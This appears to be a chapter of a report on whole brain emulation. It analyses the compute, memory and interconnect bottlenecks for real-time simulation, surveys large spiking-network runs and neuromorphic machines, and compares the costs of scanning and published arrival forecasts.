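Experience with existing programs suggests that these worries are justified. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study that identified interconnect bandwidth as a key bottleneck for spiking networks. A 2020 analysis found that memory bandwidth and interconnect latency limited every type of neuron simulation it examined, especially when there were many neurons with many inputs each. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, processing power rose by a factor of about 42,400 and memory by a factor of only 540. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls the memory wall a "perennial challenge" and predicts that the connections between chips will become the main constraint as models spread over more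 chips.

The memory wall partly reflects design choices and is not a law of physics. Designers of AI chips gave up other things to get so much arithmetic capacity. Gholami and colleagues say designers could sacrifice some peak speed for better access to memory, and that ordinary processors already outperform graphics processors on problems limited by bandwidth. Placing memory on top of the logic, or right beside it as neuromorphic chips do, shortens the distance data must travel. A machine built for emulation would probably look slow if judged by its peak FLOPS.

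### Steps that have to happen in order

More hardware can provide more arithmetic and more memory bandwidth, but it can't make a model's time steps happen simultaneously. The state at each step depends on the state at the one before. To keep up with a living brain, a computer has to finish each step in no more time than the step represents. The time it takes is roughly:

time per step = W/(P × s) + L

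W is the number of operations in a step, P is the number of arithmetic units and s is the speed of each. L is the time taken by the longest chain of operations that must run in order, including messages between chips. Adding units shrinks W/(Ps) towards zero but doesn't change L, so if L is longer than the time step, no amount of parallel hardware can reach real time.

The roadmap's time steps set three very different deadlines. Reaction–diffusion models, in the middle row, simulate molecules reacting and spreading through a cell. Molecular dynamics calculates the motion of individual atoms.

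| Model | Time step | Steps per simulated second | Clock cycles per step at 3 gigahertz | Distance light travels in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^4 | 300,000 | 30 kilometres |
| Reaction–diffusion | About 1 microsecond | 10^6 | 3,000 | 300 metres |
| Molecular dynamics | About 1 femtosecond | 10^15 | 0.000003 | 0.3 micrometres |

A short message between two machines in a supercomputer takes roughly 1 to 2 microseconds. An electrical model could send at least 50 such messages in sequence within one time step. Because axons are slow, it also doesn't have to exchange spikes at every step.

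In a reaction–diffusion model, sending one message could take the whole time step, which makes real time difficult but not impossible. A small molecule typically diffuses less than a tenth of a micrometre in a microsecond, so a chip modelling one block of tissue needs data only from the chips modelling adjacent blocks. Each chip could also model a thin layer of the adjacent tissue and take several steps between exchanges. Gholami and colleagues mention a family of such methods, called communication-avoiding algorithms, which do extra computation to move less data. The work per step is the greater difficulty, since a model at this level has 10^21 variables, according to the roadmap.

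Molecular dynamics is far too slow to run in real time. One clock cycle lasts as long as about 330,000 simulation steps. Even a computer with unlimited processors that finished a whole step every cycle would need almost four days to simulate one second. A single transistor takes about a picosecond to switch, which is as long as 1,000 steps. Modellers can make each step a few times longer by holding the fastest vibrations between atoms fixed, but the steps would still be far too short. Some algorithms work on several stretches of simulated time at once by guessing the state at the start of each stretch and correcting it later. They are unlikely to help much here, because molecular motion is chaotic and a slightly wrong guess soon becomes useless.

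The fastest machines for this work fall even further short. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built only for molecular dynamics, can simulate "twenty microseconds" of motion "before lunch", according to the title of its designers' 2021 paper. If that means four hours, the machine runs about 700 million times slower than real time and would need about 23 years to simulate one second. Each step takes roughly a microsecond, so its chips already exchange data very quickly. It also simulates only a minute fraction of a cell.

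Zanichelli and colleagues say that most molecular dynamics simulations cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They expect these simulations to help emulation indirectly, by showing how a channel behaves so that modellers can write a simpler equation for it. An emulation that had to track every atom could never run in real time on logic circuits.

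### Signals across a data centre

The speed of light also limits how quickly signals can cross a large machine, but this hardly matters for an electrical model. Light travels 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, or 20 in optical fibre, while a large data centre is at most a kilometre or two across. The switches that pass messages between cables cause more delay than the distance does.

The brain's fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, and light in optical fibre travels 2 million times faster. Such a spike takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, and a signal in fibre would cover 300 kilometres in that time. Gap junctions and electric fields act with almost no delay, but over such short distances that a program can usually keep the cells involved on the same chip or on neighbouring ones.

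If the simulation advances in steps of a microsecond, a signal could take more than one step to cross the building, because light in fibre travels only 200 metres in that time. Engineers would have to place chips that model neighbouring tissue close together. Long-distance spikes could still arrive in time, because a real axon would take hundreds of microseconds or more to carry them.

That arrangement wouldn't let molecular dynamics run in real time. Light travels 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, thousands of times less than the width of a processor chip. Charged atoms also affect others well beyond their immediate neighbours, so the chips would have to exchange data over longer distances.

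## How fast the largest brain simulations have run

The usual measure of a simulation's speed is its real-time factor, the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity. A factor of 1 is real time, and higher factors are slower. The table lists some of the largest runs, a much smaller circuit that has run in real time, and a machine built for spiking networks.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor | Power |
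|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point | 388 | – |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 2,400 | 13 MW |
| 2020 | SpiNNaker | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | Point | 1 | – |
| 2022 | One server node | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | Point | 0.67 | – |
| 2024 | Cluster of 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 | – |
| 2024 | Hala Point (maker's claim) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Point | 0.05 | 2.6 kW at most |
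| 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 | 30 MW |
| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not published | – |

The power figures for K and Fugaku are ratings for the whole machine on a standard benchmark, not measurements taken during the simulations.

The builders of these networks drew most of the connections at random, with probabilities based at best on anatomy or MRI, and wired none of the networks from a scanned brain. Neither the size nor the speed of a run therefore shows how closely it resembles a brain. IBM's 2012 network had three-quarters as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 250 synapses per neuron, and IBM based the neurons on the design of a planned computer chip. Most of the published models that Zanichelli and colleagues scored for realism did well on connectivity, but few had been checked much against behaviour.

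### From the K computer to human scale

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used all 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate a network with about 2 per cent as many neurons as a human brain. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the software, a version of the widely used simulator NEST. It advanced each integrate-and-fire neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and exchanged spikes between processors every 1.5 milliseconds. The connections were random, but those between excitatory neurons changed strength with the timing of spikes, a form of learning that both later human-scale models leave out.

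The wiring pattern can affect a simulation's speed more than the number of neurons does. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* describes a model with 68 billion neurons, nearly 40 times as many as in the 2013 run. It ran 578 times slower than real time, about four times faster than the smaller network on the same machine. Most neurons in the cerebellum have few inputs, and the tissue is arranged in layered sheets, which the program could divide into tiles, one for each processor.

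Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, published in a journal in 2024. They scanned one researcher's brain with MRI and divided it into cubes about 3 millimetres across. MRI can estimate how many fibres run between two cubes, but not which neurons they join or in which direction the signals travel. The team therefore chose individual connections at random, with probabilities based on the fibre counts. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30.

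The network was sparser than a real brain. Neurons in the cortex had about 1,000 inputs each and those in the cerebellum about 100, which adds up to 24 trillion connections. The published total of 47.8 trillion probably includes each connection twice, because the model gives every connection two types of receptor. The model also leaves out the delay between a spike and its arrival at the next neuron.

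Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its predicted fMRI signal followed the researcher's own, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They did this on a smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 connections per neuron, and report that much larger networks with the same statistical settings gave highly consistent signals. Because networks of such different sizes produce similar signals, an fMRI match is weak evidence that the 86 billion simulated neurons are behaving correctly. When the team fitted only the visual input during a picture-rating task and let the model produce the rest, the average correlation fell to 0.53.

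In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion, using 18,432 nodes (about 11 million processor cores) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model also has integrate-and-fire neurons and wiring based on MRI, and its synapses never change. They report a sustained rate of 24.44 × 10^15 FLOPS, about 1 per cent of those nodes' peak. They don't report how much brain time the program simulated, so its real-time factor is unknown. The rate is higher than the 1.3 × 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^16 FLOPS estimated earlier for an event-driven model of this kind, but the run may still have been slower than real time, because a real program may do far more arithmetic than estimated and use shorter time steps.

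NEST's developers are also preparing for JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) acknowledges the use of JEDI, a much smaller development system for JUPITER.

### A detailed mouse cortex

The simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, announced in November 2025, had far fewer neurons but modelled each in much more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model covers 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex and uses the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side of the project, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. He added that equally detailed but much smaller models often run thousands of times slower than real time.

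The dendrites are less realistic than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite, the project's simulator, used "perisomatic" neuron models of the type Gouwens and colleagues built, which have voltage-gated channels only at the cell body. The simulated dendrites divide a signal among many compartments but can't produce the calcium spikes found in human neurons. Arkhipov also listed learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as missing, and said that being able to run a brain model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

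### The first circuit to run in real time

The first large brain simulation to reach real time was a model of the neurons under about one square millimetre of cortex. It has 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, close to the natural density of connections, and *Constructive community race* (2025) treats it as a driver of progress in brain-inspired hardware. In 2018 a team ran it 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester. Two years later Oliver Rhodes and colleagues ran it in real time on SpiNNaker by assigning neurons to some processor cores and synapses to others. They also kept it running continuously for 12 hours.

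Ordinary processors had caught up by 2022, when NEST simulated a second of the circuit's activity in about 0.67 seconds on a single server node and 0.53 seconds on two. In 2023 a cluster of programmable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time. The human-scale model of Lu and colleagues has more than a million times as many neurons as this circuit, but on 14,012 GPUs it took only 65 times as long as the 2020 run to simulate each second of activity.

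### Where the time goes

A program that simulates a spiking network repeatedly updates the neurons, sends each new spike to the processors that hold its targets, and applies the spike to each target synapse. Updating neurons is regular arithmetic, which computers do well. The other two steps usually limit the speed. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier account of the platform Lu and colleagues used, attributes the bottleneck to memory access, communication and memory size rather than computation.

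The messages that carry spikes are very small. On LineShine they averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each process in the program also had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and to more than 90,000 in the worst case.

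When a spike arrives, the program has to fetch the synapses it affects from scattered places in memory, which is slow. If two spikes reach the same neuron at once, two threads, or parts of the program running in parallel, may also try to change the neuron's stored state at the same time, and one change can overwrite the other. Many programs prevent this with locks that make one thread wait. Feng and colleagues instead gave each thread its own set of neurons, so that no two threads change the same one.

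The processors also wait for one another. Lu and colleagues' program starts a new step only when every GPU has finished the last, so a single GPU with unusually active neurons holds up the other 14,011. This helps to explain why firing rate had a fairly small effect on their speed. Extrapolating linearly from their two lowest firing rates to zero gives about 53 seconds of computing per simulated second, even with no spikes. Most of the computing time at 7 spikes a second therefore seems to go to things that don't depend on firing rate, such as updating neurons, starting the threads that handle messages, and waiting.

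Modeling neurons in more detail doesn't remove these problems. In 2020, Francesco Cremonesi and Felix Schürmann compared two kinds of point-neuron model with a compartment model. They found that how quickly a simulation used up the available memory bandwidth depended more on how it represented synapses than on how finely it divided the neurons.

Feng and colleagues recovered some of the lost time by bundling messages and sending them while the processors did other work. They could do this because real axons are slow, so a spike in the model on LineShine took an average of 76 time steps to reach its target. Their program ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than one using standard communication routines, which sent every process many spikes it didn't need.

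Another of their methods would be hard to use in an emulation. Instead of storing randomly drawn synapses, the program can keep the starting number for its random-number generator and recreate a neuron's synapses whenever the neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 per cent of its previous level in a test on 144 nodes. The method works only because the wiring is random and never changes. A program can't regenerate a particular person's synapses from a random number, so an emulation would have to store them.

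### Bigger is easier than faster

Engineers test how well a parallel program scales in two ways. In weak scaling, they enlarge the network in proportion to the number of machines and check whether the running time stays the same. In strong scaling, they check whether adding machines shortens the running time for a network of fixed size. Real-time emulation depends on strong scaling, because the size of the brain is fixed.

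Weak scaling is easier because each machine keeps roughly the same amount of work. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes 128-fold along with the network, the main part of the simulation kept 91 per cent of its efficiency. In strong scaling, each machine gets fewer neurons, but the delay in sending a message doesn't shrink. Each neuron's targets are also spread over more machines, so the program sends more messages, each carrying less. In the extreme case described by Kunkel and colleagues, a neuron's 10,000 targets are scattered at random over 100,000 cores. Hardly any core has more than one target, and each core that has one needs a separate entry in memory to find it.

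Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model still scaled well, running about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. Their half-brain model ran 3.7 times faster when they went from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but only about 1.5 times faster when they doubled the nodes again, because the processors no longer had enough work to fill the time spent on communication.

The Fugaku run was probably close to a different limit. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 nodes, which have about 7 million cores in total. It simulated 9 million neurons, or only about 1.3 per core. Adding nodes would hardly speed up a program that keeps each neuron on one core. To reach real time, the program would have to split neurons between cores, which requires more communication, or do much less work per neuron.

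### Machines built for spikes

Neuromorphic computers avoid some of these delays by copying features of the nervous system. They place small amounts of memory beside many simple processors and have networks designed to carry spikes.

SpiNNaker has a million small processor cores of a type once common in mobile phones. Its network carries packets of a few bytes, and routers copy a packet wherever the paths to its targets divide, so the sender sends it only once. Rhodes and colleagues argued that this design could keep running in real time as networks grew. The cores run ordinary software, so researchers can program new neuron models. But the cores are slow and have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so each core can simulate fewer neurons when the neuron model is more complicated. In the real-time run, SpiNNaker used about a tenth of the energy of a conventional supercomputer but no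 less than a modern GPU.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip has circuits specialised for spiking neurons. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. According to Intel, it can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than real time. However, it has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron. Each synapse's strength also has at most about 8 bits, which makes slow learning vulnerable to the rounding errors described earlier. Intel says Hala Point isn't intended for modelling the brain.

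In 2025, researchers at Sandia simulated the fruit fly connectome on 12 Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, but the connectome was difficult to fit onto the chips because each core could store only a limited number of connections. Lu and colleagues expect the human brain's uneven, long-range wiring to cause problems for neuromorphic machines too.

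BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, is the least like an ordinary computer. Its neurons are analogue circuits whose voltage rises and falls as a neuron's membrane voltage would, so no processor has to calculate it. Because the circuits are tiny, they charge and discharge about 1,000 times faster than a living neuron in the current version, and about 10,000 times faster in the first. This speed is useful for experiments on learning, which can take days in an animal.

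This speed requires giving up some flexibility and precision. The circuits implement one family of neuron equations, and users can change the settings but not the equations themselves. A current BrainScaleS chip has only 512 neurons, with 6-bit synapses. Its transistors vary slightly, so each chip needs its own calibration. Any remaining mismatch is a fixed error rather than random noise, so, as with synapses that are all slightly too weak, the errors may not cancel out. The chip also can't slow down to match a body moving at normal speed.

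### The gap to real time at human scale

The best published speed for point neurons, from Lu and colleagues, is 1/65 of real time. Their network had 24 trillion distinct connections, while a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or roughly 4 to 40 times as many. They estimate that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware. If the work is roughly proportional to the number of synapses, a real-time version would need between 270 and 2,700 times the performance of their run. LineShine has already reached the low end of the synapse range, but its real-time factor hasn't been published, so nobody outside the project can tell how far it is from real time.

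In theory, neuromorphic hardware looks closer to emulating a whole brain. About 780 Hala Points could hold 10^14 synapses and would draw at most 2 megawatts. This assumes that the synapses would fit the hardware's limits on precision and connections, and that spikes could travel between hundreds of machines as easily as within one.

Simulations that divide each neuron into hundreds of compartments are much further from real time. The mouse cortex model ran 32 times slower than real time, and a human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time at the same level of detail would need about 300,000 times Fugaku's performance. Simulating only the human cortex, which has 16 billion neurons, would need about 57,000 times Fugaku's performance. Arkhipov thinks that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If the running time grew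 in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of its activity would take about six hours.

The Fugaku run can also be used to check the earlier estimates of computation. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOPS for it. The run took 32 seconds to simulate one second, so it used about 26 billion operations per neuron per simulated second, compared with 6 million for the five-compartment neuron considered earlier and 100 billion in the roadmap's level 5 estimate. A human brain modelled the same way would need 2 × 10^21 FLOPS to run in real time, about 20 times Colossus's theoretical peak. The programs on Fugaku and LineShine achieved 1 or 2 per cent of their machines' peak speeds.

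## What the two questions imply for when emulation could arrive

The required level of detail could move the date of a real-time human emulation by decades. In the more complex scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues, a model with five compartments per neuron needs about 10^19 FLOPS if the program updates every synapse at every step. The roadmap's level 5 needs 10^22 FLOPS, 1,000 times as much.

### How extra detail delays the hardware

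Suppose that hardware gets faster by a factor g every two years. A model that needs F times as much computation then has to wait longer by:

delay in years = 2 × ln F / ln g

For F = 1,000, the delay depends on which part of the machine limits the model. The delay is about 13 years if the limit is peak arithmetic speed, which has grown 3-fold every two years. It is 29 years if the limit is memory bandwidth, which has grown 1.6-fold over the same interval, and 41 years if it is the speed of links between chips, which has grown 1.4-fold.

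| Extra computation | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 times | 13 years | 29 years | 41 years |
| 20,000 times (roadmap level 5) | 18 years | 42 years | 59 years |
| 20 million times (roadmap level 6) | 31 years | 72 years | 100 years |

The bottom two rows start from the event-driven version of the five-compartment model, which needs about 5 × 10^17 FLOPS. The last two columns assume that data traffic grows as fast as arithmetic, which probably overstates the delay because more detailed models tend to do more arithmetic on each number they fetch.

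No amount of waiting would help a model that had to follow single atoms, since logic circuits could never run it in real time.

A project with more money can buy more chips instead of waiting for better ones. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that spending $1 billion on the computer rather than $1 million would bring the date forward by 11 or 19 years, depending on which price trend continued. But budgets are limited. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether emulation could make advanced AI safer, estimates that a five-compartment emulation able to learn would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold the synapses in memory. The memo's author used the language model Claude for many of the calculations. A model that needed 1,000 times as many chips would use 20 million, half the worldwide stock the memo projects for the end of 2026.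 At the memo's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40 million an hour. Extra chips also do little to speed up a program that already spends most of each step waiting for messages.

The hardware trends may not last, and part of the growth in peak arithmetic came from a switch to numbers with fewer bits. For 32-bit arithmetic, energy efficiency improved only about fourfold in the seven years before the H100, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement would take 35 years. Better software, however, can bring the date forward in a single step. The memo estimates that event-driven synapses would make a five-compartment model run 10 to 50 times faster, equivalent to about 4 to 7 years of growth in arithmetic speed.

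### What a slow emulation could do

An emulation that runs slower than the brain is still an emulation. Sandberg (2014) notes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project willing to accept one might succeed earlier. Running 1,000 times slower than real time would save the same 13, 29 or 41 years that a thousandfold increase in required computation adds.

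A slow emulation could run in a virtual world slowed by the same factor. That would be enough to test whether a model has the detail needed for perception or quick decisions. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 suggests using emulations for virtual experiments and drug testing, and some of that work could also use slow emulations.

Real-time speed matters when an emulation has to control a robot, hold a conversation or work alongside people. It also matters for brain processes that take a long time. At the speed of the Fugaku run, 32 times slower than real time, one night's sleep would take 11 days and a year of learning would take 32 years. At 1,000 times slower, a day would take nearly three years, so the builders could check the emulation's reflexes but could hardly find out whether its memories lasted.

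A slow emulation isn't necessarily cheap. In the memo's estimate, most of the chips are needed to store the synapses, and a slower emulation has just as many synapses. Twenty thousand chips cost $40,000 an hour, so at a tenth of real-time speed, each hour of the emulation's experience would cost $400,000.

By the memo's estimate, a machine of this size could run at up to about five times real-time speed. That is optimistic because it assumes that the chips do arithmetic at close to their peak rate. At the bandwidths given earlier, 20,000 chips would run at about half real-time speed if they had to read and rewrite every compartment in main memory at every step. Loading each group of neurons into fast memory for ten steps at a time could raise that to five times real-time speed. But the fastest published human-scale run, which used simpler neurons, was 65 times slower than real time.

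### Whether hardware or data is the bottleneck

Computing power hasn't been the main obstacle for small animals. Schons estimates that a 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, yet no one has completely emulated a worm. *Press & Media*, a page from MxSchons, the company that coordinated the 2025 report, lists as its first key finding "Data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms".

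The report itself is a little more cautious. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles for mammal-sized models, but call the shortage of data a more fundamental limitation. Their field would receive any money spent on collecting data, but the worm is good evidence for their view.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power for real-time simulation and money for scanning facilities. Opinion has shifted partly because computers have improved and partly because recent estimates assume less detail. The hardware looks manageable if emulation needs 10^19 FLOPS or less, but at 10^25, the roadmap's figure for level 6, it would again be a serious bottleneck even if all the data were available.

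The hardest data to collect are recordings from living brains. The largest optical recordings measure about 1 million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The best rate in the 1980s was about 1,000 measurements per second. If the rate kept growing as it has since then, it would reach the mouse figure in a little over 25 years and the human figure in about 55. Even then, someone would have to find a way to record deep inside a large brain without damaging it, so emulations of mammals will probably depend mostly on scans of dead tissue.

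### The cost of scanning

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen sharply. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that manually checking the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to map the brain in about five years for $100 million.

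He bases this on three developments. Expansion microscopy lets researchers trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so neighbouring cells appear in different colours. PATHFINDER, a Google program trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons, reduces human checking about 80-fold.

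The $100 million figure is probably too low for a first attempt. An 80-fold reduction in Wellcome's checking costs would leave about $90 million to $260 million, so the imaging would have to become much cheaper too. In the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

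Scaling up from the mouse, Schons gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. The memo estimates a similar cost for electron microscopy, with 190,000 microscope-years of imaging. Its estimate for expansion microscopy is only about $4 billion and 16,000 microscope-years, but that lower estimate assumes engineers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with a fast type of microscope that doesn't yet have the necessary resolution. With the microscope used to demonstrate the method, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years.

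These estimates cover the wiring and at most a few kinds of molecule. If a model also needs to include which receptors and ion channels each cell has, the scanning work multiplies. Researchers can label four to six kinds of molecule in one pass over expanded tissue, and up to 20 by staining it repeatedly. Schons says a model might need hundreds. At five per pass, 200 kinds would take 40 passes. That would raise the memo's estimates from 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000 and from $4 billion to $160 billion, if the tissue survived so many rounds of staining.

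The cost would be much lower if one model could serve for every neuron of a type, as Seung proposes. The memo predicts something similar for the rules by which neurons and synapses change over time. It estimates that a million measurements on cultured neurons would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It adds that the field might have to pay most of this only once.

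Scanning too early is also risky, because the scan destroys the brain. If researchers later discovered that they had missed an important molecule, they would have to scan another brain.

### The dated forecasts

Published forecasts differ in the detail they assume and in what they count as success.

| Forecast | Date for a human emulation | Detail assumed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap (2008) | 2019 to 2042 | Level 4 | Hardware only, for $1 million |
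| Roadmap (2008) | 2033 to 2068 | Level 5 | Hardware only, for $1 million |
| Roadmap (2008) | 2044 to 2087 | Level 6 | Hardware only, for $1 million |
| Sandberg (2014) | Median 2064 | Varied at random around level 5 | Emulation is possible; computer costs $1 million to $1 billion |
| Schons (2026) | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Wiring, electrical activity, learning, some modulators and glia | Tens of billions of dollars; small brains first |
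| Allen Institute (2026) | "A few decades away" | Wiring, activity and some molecules | A whole data centre and unprecedented funding |
| Memo (2026) | Mid-2040s at the earliest | Five compartments per neuron, plus learning | No human-level AI before then |

The roadmap's early dates are based on how fast the price of computing had fallen for supercomputers, and its late dates are based on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The fast trend has already failed. If it had continued, $1 million would have bought 10^18 FLOPS by 2019. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second, so that speed still takes about 15,000 of them, which $1 million would rent for only about 33 hours. The slow trend has held up well. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 2 billion operations a second in 2026, close to what an H100 provides per dollar if it costs $30,000. The late dates are therefore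 more credible. A project that spent $1 billion on its computer could subtract 19 years from them, which gives 2023 for level 4 and 2049 for level 5.

Sandberg later built a model that includes scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware. Each run randomly picks a level of detail, a budget, a future path for computing prices, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience will be ready. Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. In 20 per cent of 100,000 runs, computers never became good enough. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

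The median depends heavily on how the model extrapolates computing prices. In the blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that an earlier version of Sandberg's model, with a median of 2059, assumed prices would soon reach a floor and stay there. When Sandberg fitted a steady exponential trend instead, the median moved later, to 2115, because that trend gives less weight to the rapid progress after 2000. He acknowledges that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

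Sandberg's model also suggests that which requirement is met last would affect how much warning people get. If hardware came last, emulations of smaller animals would appear well before a human one. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers were already powerful enough to run many emulations at once.

Schons's forecast depends on success with small brains. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal such as a fly or young fish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. A mouse would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Since he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion at current equipment costs, he must expect scanning to become cheaper. He also allows for costs ten times higher. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so the human one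 would represent the species in general and would not have any particular person's memories.

The Allen Institute gives the same forecast of three to eight years for fish and flies. This is weak confirmation, because Anton Arkhipov, a researcher there, wrote the 2025 report with Schons and others. The memo also relies on Schons for its dates, so the three forecasts from 2026 are not independent.

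The memo interprets Schons's forecast as applying to an emulation whose synapses never change, which could behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Schons lists learning as a requirement for an emulation, but the hardware figures he quotes leave out long-term changes in synapses. An emulation that learned normally for months could therefore arrive later than his date, especially if learning depends on chemistry that the scan doesn't capture.

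Hardware delays emulation only if it is ready later than the data. Suppose the data arrive in 2048, in line with Schons's forecast, and today's computers can already run a five-compartment model in real time. If emulation needed 1,000 times as much computation as that model, arithmetic would be fast enough by 2039, before the data arrive. Memory bandwidth would not be sufficient until 2055, seven years after the data, and links between chips would not be sufficient until 2067. The extra detail would probably delay the data as well.

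### Whether human-level AI comes first

The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If so, AI would probably arrive before human emulation and could help build it.

AI can most easily speed up work that happens on a computer. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting tracing done by software. At that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, but programs such as PATHFINDER may eventually do nearly all of this work. AI could also choose better experiments and find ways to run models with less computation. It can't replace missing data so easily. In the zebrafish prediction test, an automated search reduced the computation but not the error.

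Work with tissue and animals is harder to speed up. The memo estimates how quickly an AI far more capable than people could produce a human emulation, with about $10 billion of equipment for the final scan. It allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, because each batch of cultured neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take two to four months. Scanning the human brain would also take two to four months, since the chemical preparation alone takes several weeks. Most of these steps must happen in order. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic total and says the work could easily take more than a year, although its summary says "several years".

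The longer estimate is more believable. Two to four months is not enough to find out whether an emulated mouse still behaves like a real one half a year later. Running the emulation faster than real time would not help, because the real mice used for comparison would still need the full half year. The schedule also leaves room for only one or two failures. If a mouse emulation behaved wrongly because of a missing molecule, researchers would have to identify the molecule, prepare another brain and repeat the scan.

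Molecular simulations might replace some of the experiments on cultured neurons. By the memo's estimate, the simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the experiments. But AI could improve the simulation algorithms, whereas it probably couldn't make neurons mature much faster.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole path dramatically, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. If work with tissue and animals took half of a 20-year project, the project would still take ten years even if everything else were instantaneous. The memo's schedule is much shorter, partly because it assumes tens of thousands of microscopes working at once. But fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation.

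Human-level AI could also reduce the demand for emulations. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Companies that only wanted intellectual work would have little reason to pay that much, so funding would have to come from people who specifically wanted a human brain, for instance to do medical research.
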